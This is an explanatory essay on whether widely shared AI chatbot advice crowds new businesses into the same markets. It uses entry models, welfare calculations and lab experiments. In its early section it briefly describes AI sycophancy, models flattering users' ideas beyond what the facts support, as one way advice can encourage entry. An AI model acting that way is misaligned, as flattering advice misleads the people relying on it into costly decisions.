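# Shared AI Advice and Crowding into the Same Markets

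## Three ways shared advice could crowd a market

AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have become a common source of advice on starting a business. A few companies supply most of them, so many future competitors now consult the same model, or models that give similar answers. Economists have long studied why too many firms enter a market. More recently, computer scientists have studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with highly correlated outputs. Shared AI advice about new businesses falls under both subjects.

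Suppose several thousand people in different cities, each with some savings and no firm plan, ask the same model in the same month which small business to start. Each gets a list with house cleaning, mobile car detailing and an online shop for pet accessories near the top. Each list seems reasonable on its own, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares the conversations. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, describe the same pattern for consumer products. One request for ten fitness product ideas returns an inventive list, but the same needs and kinds of product recur over a hundred fresh sessions.

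Whether this does any harm depends partly on geography. If a thousand people start cleaning houses in a thousand different cities, each city gains one cleaner and probably nobody notices, but if they all open online shops selling the same pet accessories, they compete with each other in the same search results.

### Level, correlation and duplication

People who worry that shared AI advice will crowd markets tend to conflate three claims. The first is that advice makes more people start a business (level of entry). The second is that it sends the people who start businesses to the same markets (correlation). The third is that it leads them to offer nearly the same product to the same customers (duplication).

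Entry here means starting to sell in a market. A market's capacity is the number of entrants it can hold before the next one would earn more elsewhere. Suppose a town has four small markets, each with a capacity of five, and that without advice, twenty people would start businesses and happen to spread evenly across the four markets.

| | Cleaning | Catering | Tutoring | Bicycle repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
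| No advice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Higher level only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation only | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Duplication only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, but in every market the five firms are near-copies |

If advice only raises the level of entry, twelve extra people enter and every market ends up three over capacity. If it only correlates choices, the number of founders stays at twenty, but cleaning has nine firms too many while each of the other markets has room for three more, so some parents cannot find a tutor. If it only causes duplication, the number of registrations in each industry does not change. But the five cleaners all sell the same weekly package to the same streets, and they split customers whom five different cleaners would have served in different ways. Capacity may then fall, because near-copies draw on a smaller pool of demand and have little except price to compete on.

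The claims also need different evidence. Counts of new firms help test claims about the level of entry, and the spread of those firms across industries helps test claims about correlation. Testing for duplication requires comparing what the firms sell.

Encouragement from AI can even work against correlation in people's choices. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. A sycophantic model praises whatever idea each person brings, so people who start with different ideas should still make different choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice nevertheless made participants' choices converge, and its analysis suggests that the information in the advice was part of the reason. Advice could therefore make people bolder without making their choices more alike, or the reverse, so a finding about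 one effect should not count as a finding about the other.

"Excess entry" has two senses, and a market can have one kind without the other. In the private sense, it means more entrants than the market has capacity for, so that some of them would have earned more elsewhere. In the social sense, it means more entrants than would maximise total welfare, including that of customers and existing firms.

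### Why two people get the same answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed during training. Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights, so two people who type the same question draw from the same distribution of answers, and only the random picks differ.

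Random picks do little to reduce crowding when some answers are much more likely than others. Suppose the first business in the answer is cleaning with probability 0.4, detailing with 0.3, tutoring with 0.2 and catering with 0.1. Of a thousand people who ask, about 400 will see cleaning listed first, give or take about 15. The agreement rate, meaning how often two independent respondents give the same answer, is the sum of the squares: 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. An even spread over forty kinds of business would lower it to 0.025.

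The lopsidedness comes from training. A company first trains the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, so the model assigns high probability to ideas that appear often in the web's many lists of business ideas. In preference tuning, people or other models then compare candidate answers, and further training adjusts the weights to favour the answers they rate higher. Safe, familiar suggestions are likely to please most raters, so this step probably narrows the range further.

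A serious counterpoint is that real users do not all type the same question. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) separates collective advice, which every competitor receives in identical form, from individualized advice, and counts chatbots as individualized because their answers vary with each user's prompt. That seems right for a founder who describes a trade, a neighbourhood and a budget, but less so for someone who just asks what business to start with $5,000. Personal details spread users across markets only if users supply them and the details change the recommendation as well as the wording.

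Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a comparison of AI and human legal judgments, lists the likely reasons: developers draw on overlapping web data, use similar architectures, train models for the same objective, predicting the next token, and apply overlapping fine-tuning methods. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, gives a similar explanation for why founders with comparable prompts may receive similar ideas. Researchers dispute how similar the answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strikingly similar responses across more than 70 models, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) attributes much of that similarity to the responses answering the same prompt.

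A "shared advisor" is either one AI model or several models that answer alike, consulted by many people who compete with one another. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model this situation. In the model, people who look like independent players become coupled through the company that advises them, even if they never communicate and their interests conflict. In a one-off interaction where everyone follows the advice, this coupling can change the outcome only if some provider advises more than one of the participants, as when users of a popular model open rival shops.

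### How many people ask, and which models

ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI cited 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. About half of U.S. adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew's companion chart, *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), shows 44% using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 6% Claude.

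Use has become somewhat less concentrated. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of users across mobile and web fell below half for the first time in March 2026. Even so, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

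If each person used a single assistant, those shares imply that two people picked at random would have the same provider roughly 30% of the time. If ChatGPT and Gemini also gave the same business advice, the two people would in effect share an advisor about 56% of the time. The crowding implied by market shares therefore depends heavily on how much rival models agree.

Only some of this use is advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks practical guidance among the leading uses of ChatGPT, alongside writing and information-seeking. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Career questions made up 26% of that group and personal finance 11%, together about 2% of all the conversations. Questions about starting a business can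 only be part of that 2%, since the same categories cover job offers and credit card debt.

*Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026) estimates that at least 4 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. This is the most direct count, based on OpenAI's analysis of messages from over 300,000 randomly sampled US users on consumer plans. About 29% of the 4 million had not yet started, according to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), so advice could still change whether and where roughly 1.2 million people enter a market. A separate survey, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that 47% of entrepreneurs who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share in 2023.

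Marketing and branding each account for 15% of prospective founders' ChatGPT use, and product and software development for 13%, while business ideation and validation account for only 6%. Most of these founders seem to arrive with a venture already in mind, so the model's advice has more opportunity to make their businesses look and sound alike than to influence which market they enter. But Wadman's classifier counted only messages that tied the user to a business or explored a specific idea, so it probably misses many people like those in the opening case, who ask for a business idea because they don't have one yet.

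Prospective founders' plans cluster somewhat. Retail and e-commerce, professional services, and home and trade services together account for 65% of prospective founders, compared with 55% of people already running a business. These figures don't establish whether ChatGPT influenced anyone's choice, since online shops appealed to first-time founders long before it existed.

Many people also ask what a business would earn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) counts nearly 3 million US messages a day about pay and earnings, and classes 18.4% of them, or roughly half a million, as entrepreneurship questions. These skew towards creator businesses, consulting and personal services. A typical question is how much the owner could realistically earn after costs. The owner's actual earnings depend on how many other people are about to enter the same market, including those who asked the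 same question at around the same time.

### From one answer to a crowded market

Several things have to happen before similar answers turn into a crowded market, and the process can break down at any of them.

The first way is encouragement, which requires the advice to bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Flattery or a competent business plan could do this. Lower startup costs could also bring them in without any encouragement. In its account of AI as a "first hire", OpenAI argues that generative AI lowers the fixed costs of a new business, since one person can handle marketing, bookkeeping and compliance without hiring help. Lower costs also raise the market's capacity for firms, because a firm with small overheads can survive on fewer customers. A rise in the number of new firms is therefore weak evidence of encouragement, and even weaker evidence of excess entry in either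 sense.

The suggestions also have to be more similar to one another than the advice the same people would have heard from friends, magazines and franchise brochures. Founders crowded into fashionable trades long before language models, so AI advice should be compared with those older sources. Comparing it with an ideal planner who spreads everyone out perfectly would be too strict. People must then act on the suggestions, and we can't tell from chat transcripts alone whether they do.

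Shared errors make similar suggestions more harmful. When people judge a market separately, some overrate it and enter while others underrate it and stay away, so their mistakes partly cancel. If they all take their estimate from one model, they all make the same mistake. For example, if the model's figure for car detailing is 20% too high, everyone who asks gets the same inflated figure. Even an accurate figure can mislead if it is a national average and the local market is already full.

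Accurate advice about a local market can still fail, because too many of the people who receive it may enter that market. Suppose fourteen people receive the model's correct answer that the town has room for five cleaners. If all fourteen enter, they will all earn less than the answer implied. Avoiding this requires some way to divide the openings. The model could vary its answers in proportion to the room in each market, or users could allow for the others who are asking. Shaki and colleagues suggest that developers today typically optimise models to be useful to each user individually, which does not account for how many others receive the same recommendation.

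The third way is imitation, which doesn't require AI. Founders watch one another, and when a few early cleaning firms have full calendars, founders who never consulted a model start cleaning firms too. This can turn a small initial skew toward one market into a large one. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because two near-identical firms may have had the same advisor, or one may have copied the other.

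## When entry is excessive and what correlation costs

Founders lose money in a crowded market, but their customers may benefit because prices fall. Whether a market has too many firms for society as a whole depends on both effects. Long before AI, economists found that too many firms can enter even when every founder judges the market correctly. Any harm from shared advice adds to the harm from this excess entry.

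### Why free entry can attract too many firms

In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) compared the number of firms that enter a market freely with the number that would maximise total welfare. In their model, every firm pays a fixed set-up cost, and a planner can limit how many firms enter but can't control what they do afterwards. They showed that free entry brings in too many firms if entry raises total output but lowers output per firm, and the price stays above marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit).

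The cause is business stealing. A new cleaning firm takes some of its customers from existing cleaners. The founder counts those sales as a gain, but society doesn't, because somebody was already cleaning those houses. When one more firm enters a market of N firms, total welfare changes by roughly

entrant's profit − N × (price − marginal cost) × (drop in each firm's output)

Founders keep entering until an entrant's profit falls to zero. The last entrant then has no profit to offset the loss from the sales it takes from existing firms, so its entry lowers total welfare.

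The Cournot model, in which firms choose their quantities at the same time and the total determines the price, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose the price is a − Q, where Q is total output, and each firm has a fixed cost F and no marginal cost. A firm that produces q earns q(a − Q), and it does best when q = a − Q. With N identical firms, Q = Nq, so each produces a/(N + 1). The price is also a/(N + 1), and each firm earns a²/(N + 1)² before paying F. Founders enter until that just covers F:

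N + 1 = a/√F

Total welfare is what the output is worth to customers minus all the set-up costs, or (a²/2) × [1 − 1/(N + 1)²] − NF. Another firm raises it only while a²/(N + 1)³ is larger than F, so the best number of firms satisfies

N + 1 = (a²/F)^(1/3)

With a = 8 and F = 1, seven firms enter when three would be best.

| Firms | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Customers' surplus | Total welfare |
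|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.56 | 20.48 | 26.72 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The fourth firm sells 1.6 units, but each of the other three cuts its output by 0.4, so only 0.4 units are new. Customers value those at 0.72, less than the set-up cost of 1. The founder still makes a profit of 1.56, because three quarters of the firm's sales are taken from rivals. For the seventh firm, that share is six sevenths.

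Seven firms is far more than the best number, three, but the extra entry lowers welfare by only 2.5, which is 7.8% of the most the market could yield if production and set-up cost nothing. The founders lose, as their combined profit drops from 9 to zero. Customers are better off with seven firms than with three, so someone who cares only about customers would not call this entry excessive.

OpenAI's account of AI as a "first hire" depends on AI lowering set-up costs. If the set-up cost F drops from 1 to about 0.09 in the example, 26 firms enter when eight would be best. The number of excess firms grows from four to 18, but the welfare loss halves to 3.8%. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the loss disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided competition pushes the price towards marginal cost. Many very cheap new businesses may therefore do little social harm. But AI doesn't remove every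 set-up cost. A founder who leaves a job for a year still gives up a year's pay.

Cheap production can also cause damage that this model leaves out. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) adds harm from pollution that rises with the volume of AI-generated content. If that harm is large enough, cheaper AI production lowers total welfare even though it lowers prices. This harm seems more relevant to a founder who sells AI-written e-books than to one who cleans houses.

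*Staged Entry* (2025), which calibrates a model to US Census data on new firms, estimates that using ideal taxes and subsidies to correct entry decisions across the whole economy would yield a gain of slightly less than 1% in its central scenarios. The model covers how firms raise or lower one another's entry costs, so it doesn't measure business stealing directly. It also allows for several possible equilibria, and the gains could be larger if the economy is stuck in a bad one.

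### When more entry, or even duplication, helps

The result above is about firms that sell the same thing. When products differ, a new firm also gives customers something they couldn't buy before, and it can't charge them for all of that benefit. Someone who would have paid $60 for a vegan caterer might pay $45 and keep the difference. This pushes towards too little entry. Mankiw and Whinston find that either effect, variety or business stealing, can outweigh the other. In a model by the economist Michael Spence, too few firms always enter, while under other assumptions about demand or competition, too many do.

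Near-copies add little or no variety, so the argument that entry is socially excessive applies again when ventures duplicate each other. Duplication also reduces the number of firms a market can support. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) gives a profit formula for firms that compete on price, with a parameter that runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With a demand parameter of 8 and a set-up cost of 1, as before, the formula implies that the market can support nine firms when the parameter is 0.5 but only three when it is 0.9. If a shared advisor leads nine founders to make their products that much more alike, a market that could have supported all nine becomes badly overcrowded, even though no one new has entered.

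There can also be too little entry in markets with very little competition. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, a single firm charges the monopoly price, but two firms would compete the price down to cost. A second founder could never recover the set-up cost, so no second firm enters, even when customers would gain more than that cost. The loss can approach 25% of the market's potential surplus, about three times the loss from having seven firms instead of three. Polo shows that more firms also make it harder to keep prices high by tacit agreement. If firms selling identical products value next period's profit at 80% of this period's, at most five of them can sustain the monopoly price. An overconfident founder who breaks up such an arrangement may lose money but still leave the town better off.

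Duplication can be useful, too, when nobody knows what will work. Suppose each attempt at a new kind of business succeeds with probability 0.3, and society gains 1 if at least one firm succeeds, but nothing more if others do too. One attempt has an expected value of 0.30. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51, so the second adds 0.21. The duplicate is worthwhile for society if it costs less than 0.21.

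Too many founders can still enter. If a sole winner collects the whole value and two winners split it evenly, each of the two founders expects 0.255, more than the 0.21 that the second attempt adds. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, analyse research markets where only the winner gets paid and conclude that such markets produce too many multiple discoveries. They start from the fact that independent teams often make similar advances, and point out that much of the knowledge those teams build on is public. *The road not taken*, which also models research and development, shows that duplication can be too low or too high depending on conditions, so there is no general presumption against it.

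Shared advice weakens the argument for parallel attempts because it makes the attempts less independent. Two founders who work from the same plan, with the same mistaken assumption about what customers will pay, tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 0.30. The second attempt then adds nothing for society, although its founder still expects to earn 0.15.

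### The market entry game

In the free-entry model, founders know how many others will enter. Real founders often have to decide without knowing one another's plans, as in the market entry game. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, use a standard version in which N people decide at the same time, without talking, whether to enter a market with capacity c. If K of them enter, each entrant earns r(c − K) more than they would from the outside option, which might be a job or a different business. Each extra entrant lowers the other entrants' earnings by r.

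If c is a whole number, the game is in equilibrium whenever exactly c or c − 1 people enter, because nobody could then gain by changing their decision. There are many ways to choose the entrants, and the game doesn't determine who enters. In the only equilibrium that treats everyone alike, each person enters with the same probability p.

To find p, take the position of someone who has just decided to enter. There is one entrant for certain, and each of the other N − 1 people enters with probability p, so the expected number of entrants is 1 + (N − 1)p. The person is indifferent between entering and staying out when this equals the capacity:

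1 + (N − 1)p = c, so p = (c − 1)/(N − 1)

With 20 people and a capacity of eight, each person enters with probability p = 7/19, or about 0.37. On average 7.4 people enter, which is fairly close to what happens in laboratory groups, and each expects to earn exactly what the outside option pays. Entry is not excessive in the private sense, but competition has eliminated all the gains from entering. If r = 2 and only four people entered, each would earn 8 more than the outside option. Each further entrant would reduce that gain for the others, which is business stealing again.

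### What happens when decisions are correlated

Now suppose the 20 people consult the same advisor. Each still enters with probability p, but the shared advice gives any two decisions a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0 the decisions are independent, and at ρ = 1 everyone does the same thing.

Even a correlation of 0.1 can mean large swings in entry. It could arise if the advice is favourable in half of all months and unfavourable in the rest, raising each person's probability of entering from 0.37 to 0.52 or lowering it to 0.22. On average, about ten people would then enter in a favourable month and about four in an unfavourable one. The same correlation would arise if just under a third of people followed a common recommendation to enter or stay out while the rest decided independently.

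The average number of entrants is still Np, because correlation doesn't change how often each person enters. But entering now tells a person something about the others. If one person enters, the probability that any other person does too rises from p to

p + ρ(1 − p)

The expected number of entrants, from the point of view of someone who enters, is therefore 1 + (N − 1)[p + ρ(1 − p)]. Subtract this from c, multiply by r, and put in the equilibrium value of p. The terms without ρ cancel, and since 1 − p = (N − c)/(N − 1), the entrant's expected payoff relative to the outside option is

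−rρ(N − c)

With N = 20, c = 8, r = 2 and ρ = 0.1, that is a loss of 2.4 per entrant. The average number of entrants is still 7.4, but the average entrant is in a market with 9.2, because more people enter in crowded months. Those who stay out also lose, because they tend to stay out when the market is fairly empty and any one of them would have expected to earn 1.4 above the outside option by entering.

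Correlation also makes the number of entrants swing more widely. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the size of this effect for AI agents that draw on a resource with limited capacity. With independent decisions the variance of K is Np(1 − p). Each pair of people adds a covariance, and there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

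In the example, the variance increases by a factor of 2.9, and the standard deviation rises from 2.2 entrants to 3.7. With the favourable and unfavourable months described above, the chance of more than eight entrants rises from about 30% to about 41%.

The effect is more serious in large markets. When people decide independently, random variations in their choices partly cancel out, and more so in larger groups. With 200 people and a capacity of 80, the standard deviation is 9% of capacity, compared with 27% in the small market. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 40% in the large market and 46% in the small one, so making the market ten times larger barely reduces it. Even a correlation of 0.01 would multiply the variance by about 21 if 2,000 people were considering entry. An online market with thousands of potential sellers can therefore become unstable even if the advice they receive isn't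 very similar.

None of this means that correlation brings in more people on average. If people know about it, they should enter less. Entrants break even when the number they expect to find in the market equals its capacity, which now requires

p = [(c − 1)/(N − 1) − ρ]/(1 − ρ)

In the example, p falls from about 0.37 to 0.30, and the average number of entrants falls from 7.4 to 6.0. This outcome is not stable, though, because people who stay out would then gain 3.8 by entering. If they understood this, some would go against the advice, and the correlation would shrink. Either way, understanding the correlation gives nobody a reason to enter more often than before.

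Excess entry in the private sense therefore requires another cause, such as people neglecting the correlation. They then keep entering at the old rate of 0.37, which is too high given what they will find in the market. Entry rises above the old rate only if the advice also encourages people to enter. The table shows these cases, assuming that encouragement raises p to 0.45.

| Case | p | Average entrants | Entrants as seen by an entrant | Payoff above outside option |
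|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 0.37 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Correlation, neglected | 0.37 | 7.4 | 9.2 | −2.4 |
| Correlation, allowed for | 0.30 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Encouragement only | 0.45 | 9.0 | 9.6 | −3.1 |
| Encouragement and neglected correlation | 0.45 | 9.0 | 10.6 | −5.2 |

Counting new firms over a long period would not reveal the neglected correlation, because the average in that row is the same as with independent decisions. The losses would show up in what entrants earn and in how much the number of entrants varies from one town or month to the next.

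### Choosing among several markets

Founders usually choose which market to enter as well as whether to enter. They should fill the better markets until returns are equal across all of them. *Strategic and Natural Risk in Entrepreneurship* (Morgan, Orzen and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple case in which six people choose between two contests, with prizes of 200 and 50 points. Competitors spend money trying to win, so with n people in a contest, each expects to net the prize divided by n². In equilibrium, four choose the large prize and two the small one, and all six expect 12.5 points. If advice sent all six to the larger contest, each would expect only 5.6, while any one of them could switch to the smaller contest and collect 50 unopposed.

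Entry fees can also make a market's effective capacity slightly lower than its stated capacity. In *Innovation, Entry into Multiple Markets and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Pogrebna and Schade (2009) let 14 people enter either or both of two markets with different capacities and entry fees. When the capacities are two and 12, one person enters the small market and 11 enter the large one in equilibrium, because even a small fee makes the last place in each market not worth taking.

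However, equal returns are not necessarily efficient. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model how researchers choose among problems and find that competition puts too many resources into areas with high returns. *On the Direction of Innovation*, a later version of the work, attributes this to the loss that each additional entrant imposes on everyone else in the same field. Entrants compare what they would earn in each field, but efficiency depends on what they would add. People would therefore crowd into popular fields somewhat even without a shared advisor.

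Suppose 100 founders choose among ten equally good markets, each with room for ten firms. An even spread would fill every place. If 30 founders instead follow the same recommendation while the other 70 spread evenly, seven to a market, the recommended market gets 37 firms, the others get seven each, and 27 places stay empty. If all 100 picked at random, about 12 places would stay empty.

With seven of the other 70 founders also entering, the recommended market had room for only three of the 30 people who followed the advice. Even if all 70 had stayed out, the market would still have had 30 firms, three times its capacity. Founders who think for themselves can fully offset a common recommendation only if the number of people who follow it does not exceed the market's capacity.

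How much crowding reduces total welfare depends on how well seven firms can serve a market that has room for ten. In the linear Cournot model with a = 11 and F = 1, each market has a capacity of ten firms. Founders in the crowded market lose 92% of their set-up cost. Those in the other nine markets, with seven firms each, do well because weaker competition raises the price from 1 to 1.38. Customers lose 25.8 overall and founders as a group gain 22.2, so total welfare falls by only 3.6 out of 500, less than 1%. If one founder moved from the crowded market to another, that founder would gain about 1.4, but welfare would rise by only about 0.2, because most of the founder's gain would come from rivals' sales.

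The loss would be much larger if all 100 founders followed the recommendation. Nine markets would have no firms, and total welfare would fall from 500 to about −40, because the set-up costs would exceed everything customers gained in the one remaining market. Moderate crowding mostly transfers money to founders in the neglected markets, from their customers and from founders in the crowded market. Large losses occur when whole markets go unserved, or when the missing firms would have offered something different.

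It might seem that the advisor could solve the problem by changing its recommendation every month. A two-road traffic game studied by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, shows why that isn't enough. Travel time on each road is 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters who use it. If a share s takes one of the roads, the average trip lasts

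60 + 160(s − ½)² minutes

The average extra time over many days has two parts, one from the square of the lasting bias towards one road and one from the day-to-day variance. Commuters therefore waste as much time by crowding onto a different road each day as by always crowding onto the same one. With 50 commuters, the trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and averages 60.8 if each flips a coin, but it took 95 when AI agents nearly all chose the same road. Likewise, sending everyone into cleaning in May and catering in June would overcrowd one market each month, so the recommendation has to vary between people who are deciding at the same time.

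A similar calculation applies to duplication within a market. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, treat ideas as something that people can crowd, like a road. Let Δ measure how much more alike two ideas from the same model are than two ideas that people had unaided. If X other people use the model, their formula puts the expected cost of an unoriginal idea at

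γ(1 − e^(−XΔ))

where γ is what it is worth to be distinctive. Suppose Δ is 0.01 and the model improves a founder's idea by 0.3γ. Then the model is worth using as long as no more than 35 others use it for the same task. With 100 others, the expected cost is already 0.63γ, about twice the benefit. Each new user also raises the cost for all the others, and has no reason to take that into account.

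## Entry experiments without AI

In theory, players in the market entry game should fill the market to about its capacity, and competition should leave them no better off than if they had stayed out. Experimenters have tested this with volunteers since the 1980s. Strangers come surprisingly close to the prediction when they are all in the same position. In some experiments they end up much further from it when earnings depend on skill, and researchers still disagree about why.

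### Filling a market without talking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran one of the first versions and called it the N* game, where N* is the number of entrants that theory predicts. Players had no way to agree on who would enter, but within a few trials the number of entrants was within one or two of N*, with no clear tendency to be too high or too low. Kahneman never formally published the game, but *Coordination and Miss-Coordination in Market Entry Games* (Bejarano and Shortle, 2011) quotes his later recollection that the results "struck me as magical".

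He was puzzled that nobody seemed to be producing the pattern. He talked to the players and analysed their choices, but found no consistent strategy that made sense. It took him some time to recognise the pattern as an equilibrium, in which only numbers near N* can last, whatever individual players think they are doing.

The psychologist Amnon Rapoport and several collaborators then studied the game more systematically. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) told groups of 20 the capacity before each player decided whether to enter. Total entry quickly came close to capacity, although the players followed very different decision rules. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, Rapoport, Seale, Erev and colleagues (1998) varied the capacity at random and made staying out profitable in some games and costly in others.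 The differences between players did not shrink with practice, so they were not all learning to enter with the same probability, which the simplest equilibrium requires. Total entry was still close to equilibrium, with some players entering often and others rarely.

Erev and Rapoport (1998), in *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*, found that groups of 12 converged quickly even when players knew very little. A simple learning model, in which people repeat the choices that have paid off, had predicted this.

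In *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022), 11 groups of 14 people played a standard entry game for 20 rounds. People who stayed out earned 45 points. Three entrants would earn 51.7 points each, but four would earn only 43.8 each. Theory predicts an average of between 3 and 3.8 entrants. The groups averaged 4.4, which is slightly too many, though at that level entrants earned only a little less than people who stayed out.

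So people can avoid serious crowding without anyone to coordinate them. But these players could try again a minute later, and in most of the experiments they knew the market's capacity. Someone who signs a lease on a bakery has neither advantage. The players also had no reason to expect to do better than the other entrants, while founders usually have such a reason or think they have one.

### Betting on being better than the others

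Camerer and Lovallo (1999) added this element in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* by paying entrants according to rank. They ran eight sessions of 12 to 16 people. Danková and Servátka (2019) later repeated the experiment and describe its design in detail in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*.

Each round had a known number of prizes, c (two, four, six or eight). Everyone started with $10 and decided whether to enter. People who stayed out kept their $10. The top c entrants shared $50, and the rest lost $10 each.

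| Prizes in the round | Amounts, from first place down |
|---|---|
| 2 | $33, $17 |
| 4 | $20, $15, $10, $5 |
| 6 | $14, $12, $10, $7, $5, $2 |
| 8 | $11, $10, $8, $7, $6, $4, $3, $2 |

In 12 of the 24 rounds, chance determined the ranks. In the other 12, ranks depended on how well players did on puzzles or, in most sessions, a quiz about sports and current events. Players knew which rule applied when they decided whether to enter, but didn't learn their ranks until the end. Half the sessions started with the chance rounds and half with the skill rounds. The same people played both kinds of rounds, so a general taste for risk can't explain any difference in how often they entered.

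If E people enter, and E is at least c, the entrants' combined profit is

50 − 10 × (E − c)

Each entrant beyond the number of prizes, c, costs the group $10, and the group's total payoff reaches zero at c + 5 entrants. So a market with four prizes has a capacity of nine entrants.

Combined profit averaged $16.87 per round when chance set the ranks and −$1.56 when skill did. By the formula, entrants outnumbered prizes by about 3.3 in the chance rounds and about 5.2 in the skill rounds. Nearly two more people entered per round when they were betting on their own skill, which took the market from somewhat under capacity to just over it. The main finding is the difference between the two rules, since the overcrowding itself was slight on average.

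One possible reason is that players failed to see how many others would enter, which Camerer and Lovallo call a blind spot. To check, they had players forecast the number of entrants in each round, and most players' forecasts were unbiased. If a player forecasts F entrants, the average entrant should earn

[50 − 10 × (F − c)] / F

If a player expects ten entrants for four prizes, that forecast implies an average loss of $1 per entrant. A player who cares only about the money and enters anyway must expect to beat the average. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that this kind of overconfidence, rather than wrong forecasts of the number of entrants, was the main cause of the extra entry.

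The most interesting result for founders comes from how the experimenters recruited people. They used an ordinary invitation for some sessions, but for others they told people in advance that their pay would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events, and that someone very good might earn a lot of money. The second invitation attracts people who think they are good at trivia. Anyone who accepts it should be more cautious about betting on their skill, because their rivals will be better too.

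The opposite happened. In the ordinary sessions, combined profit fell from about $20 when ranks were random to about $11 when they depended on skill. In the sessions where people had selected themselves, it fell from about $14 to about −$13, a drop three times as large. Camerer and Lovallo use the term reference group neglect for people forgetting that the others who chose to compete also think they are good. Someone who bakes better than most of their friends may open a bakery, but will then compete with others who opened bakeries for the same reason.

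### Trying it again with women and men

Six of the eight original sessions had only male participants. Danková and Servátka ran eight new sessions in New Zealand with 59 women and 59 men, and couldn't reproduce the main result. Combined profit averaged about $29 under chance and $26 under skill, a gap that could easily be due to luck (p = 0.19). The average number of entrants rose only from 5.75 to 6.26. When they left out the first two sessions, in which the number of prizes followed a different order, they found weak evidence of the original effect (p = 0.08).

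The first experiment showed no sign of reference group neglect. Profit fell by about $5 in the self-selected sessions and by about $1 in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Women who had responded to the invitation about trivia entered less often than women in the ordinary sessions, which was sensible because they did worse on the quiz than the men. In a second experiment, which replaced the quiz with addition problems, men and women performed equally well and entered equally often. Neither skill ranking nor self-selection affected entry.

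These results don't establish that the original effect was specific to men. The men in the self-selected New Zealand sessions entered only slightly more often than the men in the ordinary ones, and that difference wasn't significant either. Entry was also lower than in the original even when chance set the ranks, so the two groups of participants differed in more than gender. With only eight sessions in each study, one group unusually keen to enter can make a large difference to the results. In one New Zealand session, combined profit under skill was less than half of what it was under chance. Reference group neglect probably occurs, but the evidence is too thin to assume that founders in general are prone to it, or to estimate the size of the effect.

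### Why easy markets fill up

In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm but decided against it, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups based their decision mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. This can also reduce entry, because people who find a task hard may forget that it is hard for their rivals too. In entry experiments, Moore and colleagues, as well as other researchers, found too many entrants in markets that depended on easy tasks, which drew entrants away from markets that depended on hard ones.

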